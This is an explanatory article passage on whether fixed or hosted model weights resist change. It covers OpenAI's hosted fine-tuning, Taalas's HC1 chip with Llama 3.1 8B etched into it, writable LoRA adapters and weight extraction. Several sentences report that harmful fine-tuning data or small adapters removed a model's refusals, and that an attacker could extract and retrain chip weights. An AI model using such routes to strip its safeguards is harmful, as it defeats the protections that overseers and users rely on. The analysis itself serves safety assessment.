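A company that offers hosted fine-tuning runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. In OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer specifies a supported model and a dataset, and OpenAI returns the job's status and eventually the new model's name. The customer can use the new model through OpenAI's service but doesn't receive its weights.

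The customer also controls some settings. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists four for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They are the batch size, a multiplier for the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and beta, which controls how close the new model must stay to the old one. None of them lets the customer choose which weights to train. In 2024, customers who wanted further settings or other ways to train a small part of the model had to work with the company's technical teams, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*.

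Under this arrangement, customers can't unfreeze the weights because they have no training script to edit. They can still influence the model's behaviour through their data, though, and enough harmful examples overcame the freezes that Lee and colleagues tested. Unlike someone who has released the weights, a provider can screen the dataset before training, test the new model afterwards and decline to run it.

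A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* announces that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed it to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their existing models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Businesses can still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon, according to the software company Tessl.

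This protection stops customers from changing the weights, but the provider can still change any of them at any time. It also ends if someone steals the weight file.

### A language model in a chip

In February 2026, the Canadian company Taalas released HC1, a chip with the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Taalas did this for speed and cost, not safety. Ordinary chips spend much of their time and energy fetching weights from memory. Building each weight into the circuit that uses it avoids this. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Bajic, says HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as competing systems. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 from the public demo.

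Taalas's HC1 chip stores the base weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set by the pattern of the chip's layers, so software cannot rewrite them after manufacture. The chip also has SRAM, which is writable. Taalas executives told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that the SRAM holds adapters and the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far.

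HC1 keeps its weights constant for the life of the chip, but they differ slightly from the ones Meta released because Taalas rounded them to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers to fit the model on the chip. A 3-bit number can take only eight values. If these ran from −1 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25, a weight of 0.6 would become 0.5. A 6-bit number can take 64 values, and in steps of 1/32 the same weight would become about 0.594. Taalas may space its values differently, but the rounding causes the same kind of error. Bajic acknowledges that it made the model somewhat worse than the version on ordinary graphics processors, and plans to use a standard 4-bit format in the next generation.

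Taalas can still put different weights into the next batch of chips. According to The Next Platform, this requires changing two metal layers and takes about two months. A data centre could then swap the cards, much as it would replace a weights file, but more slowly and at greater expense.

AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors (AMD, 2026). 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reported that AMD completed the purchase on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

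### Changing what a fixed chip does

Bajic says that HC1 supports fine-tuning through LoRA. The matrix W stays fixed in the circuits, and the chip can compute the contribution of an adapter BA held in SRAM and add it to W's output. If a manufacturer etched both weights of the two-weight network into a chip but allowed an adapter on w1, an adapter of −8 would give an output of 0.5·(2 − 8) = −3 for x = 1.

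A large enough adapter could replace W completely, by setting BA to the difference between W and any other matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this could take about 34 million adapter numbers, twice as many as W contains. The size of the SRAM therefore limits how much of the model an adapter can replace. A contractor for Taalas writes in The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* that the chip can take large adapters, but small ones may be enough to change refusals. LoRA training by Wang and colleagues made Llama-3.1 8B answer most harmful requests with every original weight frozen. HC1 contains a coarser version of a model from the same family, and storing W in ROM would not make it less vulnerable.

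The manufacturer could make a chip accept only adapters with a valid signature, or leave out the adapter memory. But without that memory, repairing a mistake in the base model would require making new chips. Guan and colleagues gave their TOM chip writable adapters partly for this reason. They expect manufacturers to update the read-only base model perhaps once a year, and want the adapters to correct model errors and manufacturing defects between updates. *ROMA* (2025) also combines a read-only base with writable adapters.

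Some chips fix their base weights less firmly. *PRIMAL* (2026) also keeps adapters in SRAM, but stores the base weights in resistive memory, which retains its contents without power. The developer normally writes the base weights only once for each model, but this is for convenience, and someone with access to the chip's programming circuits could presumably rewrite them.

Even a chip without adapters needs some writable memory, because a transformer has to keep track of the user's text. A prompt can therefore still change its answers. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose going much further than HC1 by building almost the whole computation into a material, such as a block of glass whose internal structure bends light in the required way. They still expect most such devices to need programmable hardware around them to adapt them to particular tasks. Whoever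 controls that hardware could alter the input before it reaches the fixed part or the output after it leaves.

A fixed chip also doesn't protect other copies of the model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and retrain it on an ordinary computer. If a model's weights are secret, an attacker would first have to extract them from the chip. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, estimates that building weights into the wiring raises the cost of extracting them from $2,000 to more than $50,000, but concedes that the chip could also leak information in other ways, such as through its power use. An attacker who succeeded could then retrain the extracted copy.

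### Who can change what

The table assumes that each measure works as intended. It leaves out prompts, which can influence a language model's behaviour in every row.

| Method | Who can still change the number? | Who can still change the behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing, with public weights | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the file |
| Constant in the code, with public code | Anyone with the code | Anyone who can edit the code or train the other weights |
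| Resistance to retraining, with public weights | Anyone with the file | Anyone with the file, though retraining may cost more |
| Checksum or signature, with public weights | Anyone with the file, but a check reveals the change | Anyone with the file, including by adding an adapter that the check doesn't cover |
| Encrypted weights in a verified enclave | Whoever controls the keys and the approved software | The same people, and anyone they allow to add adapters |
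| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider | The provider, and customers through their training data and settings |
| HC1 | Nobody on an existing chip, but the manufacturer can make new ones | Anyone who can load an adapter |
| Fixed chip without adapters | Nobody on an existing chip, but the manufacturer can make new ones | Anyone who controls the hardware or software around it |
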